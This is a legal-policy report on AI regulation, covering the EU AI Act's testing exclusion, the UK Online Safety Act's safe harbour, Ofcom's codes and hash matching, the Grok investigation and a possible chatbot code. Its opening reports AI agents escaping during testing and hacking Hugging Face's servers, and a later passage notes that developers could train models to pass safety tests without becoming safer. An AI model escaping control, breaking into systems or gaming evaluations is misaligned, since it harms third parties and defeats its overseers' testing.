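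Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, made a similar argument in comments to Euronews. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes his view that the law "never envisaged" rogue agents escaping during testing. Scannell also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the hack of Hugging Face affected customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares such incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator should have the power to act, but it doesn't show that the Act grants that power, because the definition depends on whether a company supplied the model, not on whether the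 model had effects in the EU.

The Commission could also cite the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", since an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, because nobody intended the agent to be there.

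The exclusion, however, covers only activity before a model goes on the market, and this limit may help the Commission more. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported that the incidents happened before release. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models involved as the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when the test took place, the exclusion would no longer protect tests of that model. OpenAI might reply that it was testing a new version, and the dispute would then be about when a changed model becomes a different one.

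The Commission could also treat the escapes as evidence of whether companies met their duties for the models they did release. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Virkkunen said in July that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. If a test version of Corvane's Tern escaped in August and Corvane released Tern in September, the Commission could ask whether Corvane took the escape seriously in its risk assessment.

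This seems to be the Commission's best argument, and it fits the reporting. Stanciuc writes that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The same argument would also justify questions about tests of an unreleased model, as long as the answers help the Commission assess whether a released model complies.

The argument is weaker for a model that a company never releases in the EU. If Corvane kept a more powerful model for its own researchers and that model escaped, the Commission would have to connect the escape to the risks of Tern or another product on the market. If it could not, the exclusion would probably protect Corvane from the AI Act, however much damage the model did. Article 2(8) still requires companies to follow other EU law when they test models, and national laws on hacking and compensation could also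 apply.

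## How does the UK safe harbour work, and where does it end?

A provider that takes every relevant measure an Ofcom code recommends for a duty has legally complied with that duty, even if Ofcom later decides the measures were too weak. But Ofcom can dispute whether the provider took the measures, and it can change the code for the future. Some duties also fall outside the codes, including the duty to assess risks. This duty is important because the assessment largely determines which measures a provider needs to take.

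### Section 49, clause by clause

Under section 49(1) of the Online Safety Act, a provider "is to be treated as complying with a relevant duty" if it takes the measures that a code recommends for that duty. Ofcom calls this a "safe harbour" in *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, which explains the first codes on illegal content, and accepts that it has "no discretion" over it.

Under section 49(7), a provider needs to take only the measures that are "relevant to the provider and the service in question". The codes therefore specify which services each measure applies to, often by size and level of risk. A company that runs two services has to check the measures separately for each.

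Section 49(9) lists the duties that the safe harbour covers. The most important are the duties to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The list also includes duties on content reporting, complaints, and content of journalistic or democratic importance. Section 49(4) applies the safe harbour to the duties on fraudulent advertising, which have their own code.

The Act separately requires providers to have regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy, and safety measures can affect both. A filter that removes illegal images may also remove lawful ones, and it has to scan people's files to work. Under section 49(2) and (3), a provider is treated as meeting these duties too if it takes the relevant measures that include safeguards, such as a way to appeal. Without this rule, a provider could install the filter the code recommends and then face a complaint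 that the filter disregarded its users' rights.

On privacy, the safe harbour covers only the duty in the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a June draft that combines existing measures with planned amendments, warns that the Information Commissioner's Office expects full compliance with data protection law. A provider could therefore satisfy Ofcom and still face action from the Commissioner over how it stored the data it scanned.

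### Taking alternative measures

A provider can leave out a code measure and protect users in some other way. Section 49(5) then requires it to have particular regard to freedom of expression and privacy. It must also keep a record of what it did, how that meets the duty, and how it took account of users' rights.

Ofcom judges a provider's alternative measures on their merits. Section 49(6) requires it to consider whether they cover all the relevant areas of the service, including design, content moderation and staff policies, and, where appropriate, whether they include safeguards for users' rights. A provider that neglected the other areas would struggle to show compliance, even with an excellent detection tool.

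A provider that uses an alternative to a code measure must still comply with its duty under the Act, which for illegal content means taking proportionate measures. A cheaper method that catches slightly less might be enough for a small service, although the provider would need good evidence for it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* says providers may use alternatives if they can "demonstrate equivalent compliance with the duties". That wording could mislead readers into thinking an alternative must achieve everything the code measure would have achieved.

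Google and the trade association techUK worried that Ofcom would penalise providers for using alternatives to the measures in its codes, and Meta wanted the safe harbour to cover more than one option for each measure. Ofcom replied that providers may use alternatives if they record how these meet their duties, but recognised that some would prefer the safe harbour to any risk of non-compliance. Some of Ofcom's measures partly meet Meta's request because they define an outcome and let the provider choose the method.

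### How Ofcom and the courts use the codes

Under section 50, reproduced in *Codes of practice about duties*, failing to follow a code "does not of itself make the provider liable to legal proceedings". The section also doesn't reverse the burden of proof, whereas the 1974 workplace safety law does when an employer departs from an approved code.

Either side can still use the code as evidence in a dispute, and a court must take any relevant provision into account. Ofcom must do the same when it uses its information and enforcement powers. Suppose a provider argues that automatic scanning would be disproportionate for a service of its size, but the code recommends scanning for services of that size. Ofcom has already concluded that the measure is proportionate for them, so the provider will have to explain why its own service is different. A good explanation might be that its users can't upload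 images.

Courts and Ofcom have to consider a provision only if it was in force at the time in question, so they don't have to measure a provider's conduct in 2025 against a recommendation that came into force in 2027. A provider that took every relevant measure in force in 2025 has the stronger protection of section 49 for that year anyway.

### An example: matching uploads against known abuse images

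Organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation keep databases of "hashes", digital fingerprints of images that experts have identified as child sexual abuse. A service can compute a hash for each uploaded file and compare it with the database. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the technique. Cryptographic matching finds only identical files, so it can miss a slightly altered image. Perceptual matching also finds similar images, and Ofcom recommends it for that reason.

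The measure is called ICU C9. In the June 2026 draft, Ofcom recommends it for three groups of services:

- large services at medium or high risk of hosting these images
- services at high risk with more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK
- file-sharing and file-storage services at high risk, whatever their size

Suppose a file-sharing site called Stowell has 40,000 monthly users in the UK and rates itself at high risk of hosting child abuse images. It has no other elevated risks. Section 10(2) of the Act requires it to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering such images. The draft recommends four measures to Stowell for that duty, as far as child abuse material is concerned:

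| Measure | What Stowell should do |
|---|---|
| ICU A2 | Name an individual who is accountable to its most senior governing body for compliance |
| ICU C1 | Have systems for reviewing content it suspects is illegal |
| ICU C2 | Have systems for swiftly taking down illegal content |
| ICU C9 | Match images and videos against known abuse material |

Stowell needs all four to be sure of protection. If it has excellent matching software but has never named an accountable individual, section 49 does not treat it as complying with section 10(2). To establish a breach, Ofcom would still have to show that Stowell's measures as a whole were not proportionate, which would be difficult if the missing name were the only fault.

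#### What counts as taking the measure

Besides buying the software, Stowell should use hashes from an organisation with expertise in identifying abuse images and update them regularly. It should scan the publicly shared files already on its site within a reasonable time, and new ones before users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. It should swiftly remove or block any abuse images it finds. Human moderators should check an "appropriate proportion" of the matches, and Stowell should keep a record of how it chose that proportion and how it balanced missed images against false alarms.

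The measure leaves much of the judgement about that balance to Stowell. The table shows what happens at two settings of the software if users upload 1,220 copies of known abuse images in a month.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse images found | 920 | 1,160 |
| Abuse images missed | 300 | 60 |
| Lawful files wrongly flagged | 80 | 340 |
| Recall (share of abuse images found) | 75% | 95% |
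| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 92% | 77% |

The code recommends "an appropriate balance between precision and recall" but gives no figures. Stowell should consider how risky its service is, how good it is at spotting false alarms, and how important it is to avoid sending false reports to the National Crime Agency. For a high-risk site with competent moderators, the loose setting seems easier to defend, because the moderators can clear most of the 340 lawful files. On the strict setting, nobody at Stowell would see the 300 missed images unless a user reported them.

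#### Three possible outcomes

Suppose Stowell takes all four measures properly, and an offender uploads an abuse image that is not in any database. The software misses it, and 200 people download it before somebody complains. Even if Ofcom could prove that an AI tool for recognising new images would have caught it, that wouldn't matter under the measures in the table, which recommend matching only against known images. Stowell would still have to take the image down swiftly once it knew about it.

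Now suppose Stowell has the software but hasn't reviewed its performance for 14 months. The code recommends a review at least every six months, so Ofcom can show from the dates alone that Stowell didn't take the measure as described. Ofcom would find it harder to prove that Stowell failed to update its hashes "regularly" or chose the wrong setting, since reasonable engineers could disagree. If Ofcom won either argument, Stowell would lose its automatic compliance, and Ofcom would assess whether what Stowell did was proportionate.

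The Act requires the codes to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what each measure involves. Ofcom regards hash matching (ICU C9) as one of its more specific measures, yet the measure still depends on words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". A provider may therefore have to argue that its engineering meets those terms before it can benefit from section 49, much as a signatory of the EU code does. Once a UK provider wins that argument, however, Ofcom can't claim that the measure itself was inadequate.

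Finally, suppose Stowell uses something else. If it relied on extra human moderators, it would have a weak case, because Ofcom has concluded that people alone can't find this material at sufficient speed and scale on many services. Cryptographic matching would also be hard to defend, since it misses altered copies. An AI tool that recognises both known and new abuse images would be easier to defend. Stowell would need test results showing that the tool finds known images reliably, and a way to stop it flagging family photographs.

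### Duties the codes cannot cover

Section 9 of the Act requires user-to-user services to assess the risk of illegal content, and section 11 requires those that children are likely to use to assess risks to children. Neither duty is on the list of protected duties in section 49(9) or among the duties that Ofcom's general codes can address under section 41(10). Ofcom publishes guidance on risk assessment, but a provider that follows it isn't automatically treated as complying. The duties to keep records and to answer Ofcom's information requests are also unprotected.

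Section 49 doesn't protect risk assessments, which closes a loophole. If Stowell had rated itself at low risk, ICU C9 would not have applied to it, and it could have claimed the protection of section 49 without scanning any files. Ofcom could still have challenged the low rating directly.

According to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Im.ge* (2025), the provider of the file-sharing site had to complete a risk assessment by 16 March 2025. In February 2026, Ofcom provisionally found that it had not done so. The provider then sent in an assessment dated 3 March 2026, nearly a year late. Ofcom withdrew its provisional finding, considered the assessment, and on 29 July provisionally found that it was not "suitable and sufficient".

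Ofcom also proposes to use section 134, which in some circumstances lets it decide what a proper assessment would have found. It would treat Im.ge as having identified a high risk of hosting child abuse images. As a file-sharing service at high risk, Im.ge would then need to use hash matching to benefit from the safe harbour, or else justify an alternative. The provider could still respond, and Ofcom had not made a final decision by the end of July.

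Stowell's position before Ofcom corrected its rating is less clear. Stowell could argue that it took every measure that applied under its own assessment. Ofcom could reply that an assessment that broke the law cannot protect Stowell. But Ofcom may not need to win that argument, because it can penalise Stowell for the assessment itself.

Ofcom has already found that the message board 4chan breached its duties on illegal content risk assessment, terms of service and age checks, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom releases public 4chan decision under UK online safety rules*. The law firm RPC, in *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026), sees the case as a sign that Ofcom is willing to set short deadlines for fixing breaches and enforce them with daily penalties.

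The main criticism of the safe harbour is that the Act's rule on risk assessments doesn't deal with risks that a provider correctly identifies but no code measure addresses.

### Information requests, fines and court orders

Ofcom can demand information from providers whether or not they follow the codes. It needs this power to check claims of compliance, because only the provider may know how its hash-matching software, for example, is set up. Ofcom could ask Stowell for the record of its settings, its moderators' statistics and the dates of its reviews.

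Im.ge's provider ignored two such requests, one for its risk assessment and one for its revenue. On 17 December 2025, Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days if it still didn't answer, for a maximum of £26,000. The provider would have been fined even if Im.ge's hash matching had been perfect, because section 49 doesn't cover the duty to answer these requests.

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Before fining a provider, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice with its reasons and consider the provider's response. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make other businesses act against the provider, for example by requiring payment companies and advertisers to withdraw their services or internet providers to block the site.

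These penalties work less well against a small site abroad. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explained in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom can start seeking such a court order only while a breach is continuing, and can't get one just because a provider hasn't paid a fine. A foreign site could therefore block UK users, which ends the breach, and leave the fine unpaid. Griffiths suggested that Parliament could allow court orders for unpaid fines alone. For now, the safe harbour is probably worth most to companies with UK assets or customers that they need to keep.

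Under section 121, Ofcom can also order a provider to use accredited software to find child abuse material, including in private messages, without first finding a breach. Stowell could receive such an order even if it had taken every measure in the code, although Ofcom would have to consider the relevant parts of the code. Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the accuracy standards for this software took effect only in September 2026 and that Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool.

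### How Ofcom's hash-matching cases have ended

Ofcom has resolved several cases by persuading file-sharing services to adopt ICU C9. It had serious concerns about 1Fichier and Gofile. Because both providers cooperated, it offered them "compliance remediation", a short period to fix the problems without a formal investigation. Both introduced perceptual hash matching. On 13 October 2025, Ofcom announced that it would take no further action, and neither provider paid a fine.

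Pixeldrain's case shows how closely the measure depends on the risk assessment. Ofcom learned that two services under investigation were redirecting their users to Pixeldrain. After Ofcom raised concerns, Pixeldrain's provider reassessed the risk that people would use the site to share abuse images and introduced hash matching. Ofcom announced on 21 April 2026 that it would take no further action, again without a fine. Ofcom's *Mega’s compliance assurances in respect of Transfer.it* describes similar concerns about another file-sharing service's risk assessment and whether it used hash matching.

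Other services left the UK instead. In June 2025, Ofcom opened investigations into seven file-sharing services, including Im.ge. By April 2026, it had closed all the investigations except the one into Im.ge, after the other six sites became unavailable in the UK. A provider that leaves doesn't have to take the code's measures or justify an alternative, though Ofcom may reopen a case if the site returns.

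None of these outcomes established how well a service must carry out ICU C9 to gain the protection of section 49. Ofcom explained its decisions on 1Fichier, Gofile and Pixeldrain by citing the providers' cooperation and improvements, and didn't formally rule that they had complied with section 10. A provider with poorly configured software therefore can't learn much from these cases about how Ofcom would treat it in a dispute.

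The cases suggest that Ofcom uses the code as a practical target in negotiations. The providers could resolve Ofcom's concerns quickly by adopting the recommended measure. An alternative might also have been lawful, but Ofcom would have needed time to assess it, and the provider would have had to defend it while still under threat of an investigation.

### When Ofcom changes the code

Ofcom can amend, replace or withdraw a code, and providers must then follow the new version to keep their protection. On 16 November 2026, the government laid amendments to four codes before Parliament, along with a new code on proactive technology. The minister told Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) that the changes would extend hash matching to user-to-user pornography services. They also recommend that some providers look for previously unidentified abuse images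 and ban users who share this material.

According to Martin, the changes would take effect in February 2027 if they get through Parliament. Ofcom proposed the measures on child abuse material about 20 months earlier, in June 2025. During that time, a provider could still rely on the existing measures, even if it knew that Ofcom considered them incomplete.

Ofcom can also decide against a measure. It proposed that platforms detect fraud automatically, but dropped the idea for now because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child abuse images. It plans to consult on other harms in 2027. Until it adds a measure on fraud detection, a provider that takes all the existing fraud measures remains protected without such a tool, even if fraud on its service is increasing.

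*Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) describes the November changes as laws that "force porn sites to use tech". That overstates their legal effect, because a pornography site will still be able to take alternative measures. For example, it might accept uploads only from performers whose identity and age it has verified, and argue that this keeps known abuse images off the site. If Ofcom disagreed, the site would have to defend its checks without the protection of section 49.

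## Which AI developers do Ofcom's codes cover?

Ofcom's codes cover an AI developer only if it runs a service that the Online Safety Act regulates, and then mostly for content that users share with each other or find through a search. A company can train a very capable model and have no safety duties under the Act, because those duties apply to services. By contrast, the EU's duties for general-purpose AI apply to the provider of the model.

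Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists the three kinds of service that the Act regulates: user-to-user services, search services (which let people search more than one website or database), and services that publish pornographic content, including through a chatbot. Ofcom has codes for the first two, so they can use the safe harbour in section 49. The third must use highly effective age checks, but the safe harbour doesn't cover that duty because there is only guidance for it, not a code.

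A chatbot falls outside the Act altogether if it meets all three of these conditions: it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornographic content.

### Five companies with the same model

Suppose five companies build their businesses on one language model.

| Company | What it offers | Do the illegal-content duties apply? | Can it use the safe harbour? |
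|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor | Users design chatbot characters and share them | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Yes |
| Ferrowby | A chatbot that searches many websites | Yes, as a search service | Yes |
| Hexley | A social network with a built-in chatbot | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Yes |
| Wendle | A one-to-one companion with no search and no pornography | No | No, and it has no duty to be protected from |
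| Quarrant | Access to the model for other companies | Probably not | No, though its customers may |

For the first three companies, the duties cover only part of what the chatbot produces. If a Larkmoor user publishes a character that coaches people in fraud, other users can find it, so the duties apply to the character. It is less clear whether they apply to what the character writes in a private chat. In a November 2024 open letter, Ofcom treated everything such characters produce as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, doubts this because the Act's definition requires that another user may encounter the content. Ofcom has since moved closer to that view. According to its *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), the main safety duties don't cover a one-to-one exchange that involves neither searching the internet nor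 sharing with other users.

Ferrowby's chatbot resembles ChatGPT, which Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025) classes as a generative AI search tool. The search duties apply if the chatbot finds a page selling stolen card details and shows it to a user, but probably not if it writes a phishing email using only what the model learned in training. Rei-Anderson also questions whether the duties cover searches that the chatbot starts itself, because the Act defines search results as content presented in response to "a search request made by the user". A court might well treat the user's question as the request, since otherwise a search engine could escape the Act by putting a chatbot in front of its search box.

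At Hexley, a picture that the chatbot makes and a user posts has the same status as a photograph the user took. The duties generally do not cover a picture that stays in a private chat window, unless users can share it from there.

Adding one feature could bring Wendle under the Act. It would become a user-to-user service if it let users publish their conversations to each other, or a search service if it let the companion search the web. Wendle's lawyers therefore need to know about new features before the engineers release them.

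Ofcom's explainer doesn't discuss companies like Quarrant. Under the Act's definitions, Quarrant's customers run the services and carry the duties, even though Quarrant may be the only company able to retrain the model. Hexley could take every measure in the code and still depend on a supplier that has no duties to Ofcom.

Criminal law can also apply directly to a developer. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes new offences of making or supplying tools that generate child sexual abuse images or intimate images of real people. The child sexual abuse offence concerns tools "made or adapted" for that use, so it probably wouldn't cover Quarrant's general-purpose model. The safe harbour would not be a defence to either charge, because it only protects a provider from being found in breach of its duties under the Online Safety Act.

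### The Grok investigation

In January 2026, there were widespread reports that people were using the Grok chatbot account on X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. The AI developer xAI also provides Grok as a standalone service. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

Ofcom could investigate X because X is a social network where users were sharing the images. Ofcom wanted to know whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of the images spreading and had taken them down quickly. The same duties would have applied if people had made the images with ordinary photo-editing software.

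Ofcom could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images. The same request could therefore produce the same picture on X and on the standalone service, but the Act's illegal-content duties would apply only on X. Digital Policy Alert records this as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction, which is a slight overstatement because Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI under the rules on age checks for pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office opened a privacy investigation of both X and xAI on 3 February, covering Grok's development as well as its deployment.

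Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok in February and March using accounts Ofcom controlled. By October, Ofcom had found that some accounts could access age-restricted pornography on X without proof of age. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), this happened only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault. On 14 October, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about duties to protect children, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content.

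The investigation was still open nine months after it began. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, and it promised another update before the end of the year.

Nothing Ofcom has published shows whether X is relying on the safe harbour, but the case suggests how a provider might. The codes in force in January recommended content moderation, takedown and hash matching, but not limits on what an image generator may produce. Hash matching would not have found a deepfake that Grok had just made. X could argue that it took every relevant measure and that the codes had a gap.

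Ofcom could reasonably dispute whether X took the images down swiftly enough to have followed the code. It could also reasonably examine X's risk assessment, which the safe harbour doesn't cover. The Act requires a provider to reassess risks before it makes a significant change to its service, and giving users of a social network an image generator seems to be such a change.

### The 2026 power over chatbots

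The government announced in mid-February 2026 that it would seek powers to bring chatbots such as Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT clearly within the Act. It proposed the new power on 2 March as a late amendment to a bill on crime and policing.

The House of Lords wanted stronger measures, and on 18 March it approved amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and in April it offered to report on its progress by the end of the year. Baroness Kidron, a peer who campaigns on children's online safety, told the Lords that this was "process, not action", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The bill became law on 29 April.

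Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section lets the Secretary of State amend any provision of the Online Safety Act, with one exception, to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit priority offences, the serious crimes listed in that Act. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if little of its content is AI-generated. Wendle would clearly qualify. Quarrant probably would too, since its customers reach the model over the internet, but ministers may exempt particular kinds of service. If Quarrant let customers download the model and run it privately, the definition would be harder to apply.

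The regulations may give AI services the same illegal-content duties as social networks and search engines, or "corresponding or similar" ones. They may also let Ofcom write a code about the new duties. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

The power covers only illegal content and crime. Dangerous dieting advice from Wendle's companion to a 14-year-old would often be lawful, so regulations under section 216A could do little about it. The government plans to address risks to children separately. *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that planned restrictions on social media for under-16s would extend to chatbots.

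As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have laid any draft regulations, and Ofcom does not appear to have published a draft code for chatbots. If ministers lay no draft before 31 December, they must give Parliament the progress report by that date. The code changes that Murray laid in November concern services the Act already covers, though the recommendation to ban users who share child abuse material also applies to users who "generate" it.

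If Ofcom proposed a chatbot code in February 2027 and moved at the same pace as it did on its latest measures on child abuse material, the code would take effect in October 2028.

### Would section 49 apply to a chatbot code?

Section 216A doesn't mention section 49, so the answer depends on how ministers draft the regulations.

They could amend the Act's definitions so that a companion chatbot counts as a user-to-user service. Section 49 would then apply automatically, because the chatbot's provider would owe duties that the section already lists. The change would be risky if the regulations took effect before Ofcom had written measures for chatbots. Wendle could name an accountable executive, set up a complaints system, take any other relevant existing measures, and claim that the law must treat it as complying, even though none of those measures would make the companion less likely to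 help a fraudster.

If ministers wrote new duties for AI services instead, those duties would not be on section 49's list unless ministers added them, which the power allows. If ministers left them off, the code would serve only as evidence that Ofcom and the courts take into account. That would suit the first few years, while Ofcom is still learning which measures work, but would give companies less reason to adopt the code.

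The safe harbour would also be less secure than the present one. England and Fox point out in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny* (2026) that courts can strike down regulations but not an Act of Parliament. If a court struck down the regulations that created Wendle's duties, the code made under them would probably lose its legal force too.

England and Fox of the Hansard Society, which researches Parliament, object mainly to how broad the power is. Parliament can approve or reject regulations but can't amend them, and the wording would let ministers go well beyond what the government says it intends. In *Online Safety Act 2.0* (2026), the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation warned that ministers could in principle use the draft power to create criminal offences, and proposed ruling this out. The enacted section doesn't rule it out.

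### Does the Act suit systems that generate content?

The Act's critics doubt that extending it will do much good. Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer writing for CREATe, a research centre, argues that calling the gap a "loophole" understates the problem, because Parliament designed the Act to limit the spread of illegal and harmful content. For example, under the duty to assess risks, a user-to-user provider must consider how easily, quickly and widely people can disseminate content through its service. For Wendle, the answer would be that they can't do so at all, but that doesn't show whether the companion will help somebody plan a crime. The Act also requires providers to consider their "algorithms" but never defines the word. Because the word appears next to a reference to dissemination, it may mean only the systems that choose which posts a user sees.

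Rei-Anderson also fears that if the Act were extended, a site such as Hugging Face might have to check every model it hosts for possible illegality, and chatbot companies might feel obliged to monitor private conversations. Rei-Anderson thinks existing law, especially privacy law, already offers other ways to deal with cases like Grok.

The government argues that the present coverage is arbitrary. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the ministers wrote that the Act has an "uneven application" to generative AI, because a chatbot that answers only from its underlying model and has no sharing features escapes regulation. They argued that regulations would let the government consult on new risks and then act quickly. Many people are affected. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in 10 children and two thirds of adults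 use chatbots, and that both groups turn to them for companionship.

The government is right that the coverage is arbitrary, because a fraudulent message does the same harm whether or not the chatbot that wrote it could also search the web. Privacy law is also a poor substitute in many cases. It applies to a deepfake of a real person, but it is much less useful when a chatbot explains how to launder money.

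Rei-Anderson wrote three days before the government published its amendment, and the final wording meets part of the objection. Ministers can write duties about the design of an AI service that are "similar" to those on social networks, without copying them. They could tell providers to assess what content a model will generate instead of how far that content will spread. That would require ministers to rethink the duties, as Rei-Anderson urged, but the power also allows them to change only a few definitions.

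Extending the Act to chatbots might still leave companies like Quarrant with no duties if ministers exempted them. A parliamentary human rights committee wants to go further. In October, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the committee's recommendations would place due diligence duties on AI developers as well as the companies that deploy AI.

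The wording of the duties may also affect how much Ofcom includes in its code. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped to develop the idea behind the Act, said that Ofcom's codes concentrate on things the legislation specifically mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks. If that pattern continues and the regulations don't mention testing a model before release, Ofcom's code may include little about it.

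### What could a chatbot code recommend?

A measure in a chatbot code would have to be precise enough for both sides to tell whether a company had taken it, because vague wording would cause the same disputes as in the hash-matching measure.

For fraud, a measure might require a company to test each major update with 2,000 prompts from an approved set, and not to release it if the chatbot gives usable help with fraud in more than 1 per cent of cases. Suppose Wendle runs the test and the companion fails 14 times. That is a rate of 0.7 per cent, which is below the limit, but in a sample of that size it is compatible with a true rate of about 1.1 per cent. A careful code would therefore specify whether the limit applies to the measured rate or whether the company must be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below it. Under the second rule, Wendle would have to improve the companion or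 test it more. The code would also have to define "usable help", perhaps with marked examples, or Wendle could pass by grading generously.

If the code limited only failures, Wendle would have an incentive to make the companion refuse anything that mentions fraud, including a pensioner's question about whether a text message is a scam. The code could also limit refusals of lawful requests. The Act already requires providers to have regard to freedom of expression, so Ofcom would have a legal reason to include this second limit.

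Fixed tests go out of date. Sir Jeremy Wright, the former minister whose department published the plans for the Act, told the same Lords committee that a list of rules for online platforms is obsolete almost as soon as it is written. A deeming rule makes this worse, because a company that passes an outdated test is still treated as compliant even if the test misses newer tricks.

A partial solution could work like hash matching, where experts can add new images to the database without Ofcom having to amend the code. An expert body could maintain a set of test prompts and add to it as investigators discover new tricks. The code would only have to require companies to use the latest version. The body should keep many of the prompts secret, or developers could train their models to pass the test without making them any safer.

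The comparison is limited because a hash identifies one particular image, whereas a user can reword a prompt in many ways, and the same prompt may produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one another. Tests for child abuse images also raise a legal problem, because possessing such an image is a crime even if a computer made it. The code could therefore recommend those tests only where the law allows the tester to run them.

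Other measures would be easier to specify:

- repeat the tests within a fixed number of days after anyone reports a working way around the safeguards
- block requests to undress a person in an uploaded photograph
- keep the test results, and the version of the model that produced them, for a set period

Monitoring conversations would be more difficult. It could catch criminals whom testers did not anticipate, but it would mean scanning what people tell a companion in confidence. The Act bars Ofcom from using its codes to recommend scanning content that users communicate privately. Ministers would have to decide whether a conversation with a machine counts as private communication. Testing before release avoids that problem because it involves no users.

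Some illegal conduct would be hard to capture with a numerical limit. An AI companion might encourage suicide over several weeks of affectionate conversation without sending any single message that a test would catch. Ofcom could recommend tests that simulate long conversations, but experts would often disagree about when sympathy had become encouragement. Because nobody yet knows how to design a good test for this, ministers could leave such duties off section 49's list, as Parliament did with risk assessments, so that passing a test wouldn't automatically count as compliance.

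## What does a developer gain by signing the EU code, and what does refusing cost?

A developer that signs the EU code can more easily show that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission has promised to focus its checks on whether the developer follows the code. A developer that refuses has the same legal duties, but it must justify its own methods and can expect more questions. Most of these differences come from Commission announcements rather than the Act itself, so the Commission could change them without new legislation.

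### Promises, warnings and the law behind them

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission offered signatories "increased trust" and enforcement focused on their adherence to the code, reasoning that signatories are open about the measures they take. The AI Office knows less about how other providers comply, so it "will typically need more detailed information" from them, including about changes they make to their models. These providers may therefore receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

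The Commission also expects non-signatories to report their measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the code. According to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's web page accompanying the guidelines, they must send these reports through EU SEND, the platform that signatories use for their safety frameworks and model reports.

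| Subject | What the AI Act provides | What the Commission has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance through the code | Providers may do this | It is a "straightforward" way to show compliance |
| Focus of enforcement | The AI Office may monitor adherence, among other things | It will focus on adherence for signatories |
| Trust | Nothing | Signatories will enjoy more of it |
| Incomplete adherence at first | Nothing | It would assume good faith until 2 August 2026 |
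| Code commitments and fines | The Commission must take them into account | They may reduce a fine |
| Companies outside the code | They must show alternative adequate means of compliance | They must report their measures, for instance with a gap analysis |
| Information requests | The Commission may send them to any provider | Non-signatories may receive more |

The promise of good faith was the most generous, but it has expired, so a developer that signs in December 2026 is too late to benefit. The European Commission wrote in its questions and answers that if signatories didn't carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act" during the first year. It also offered to work closely with them so they could keep releasing models in the EU without delay. The Commission gave up little by making the promise, because it couldn't fine anyone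 during that year. The promise could still help a signatory if the Commission later tried to punish conduct from that period.

The rule on fines is less favourable to signatories than the Commission's summary of it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page requires the Commission to take account of commitments "made in relevant codes of practice", but doesn't specify whether they should lower the fine. Under the guidelines, commitments may mitigate a fine only if the company has carried them out. If a company signed the code and then ignored it, the Commission could arguably use the same rule to justify a higher fine, because the company had publicly accepted the code's standards.

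A signatory couldn't enforce all of these promises in court. The assurance about the first year might be precise enough to create a legitimate expectation, but "increased trust" is too vague. The promise on fines is also weak, since the guidelines say only that the Commission "may" treat commitments as mitigating, depending on the circumstances.

### Who has signed?

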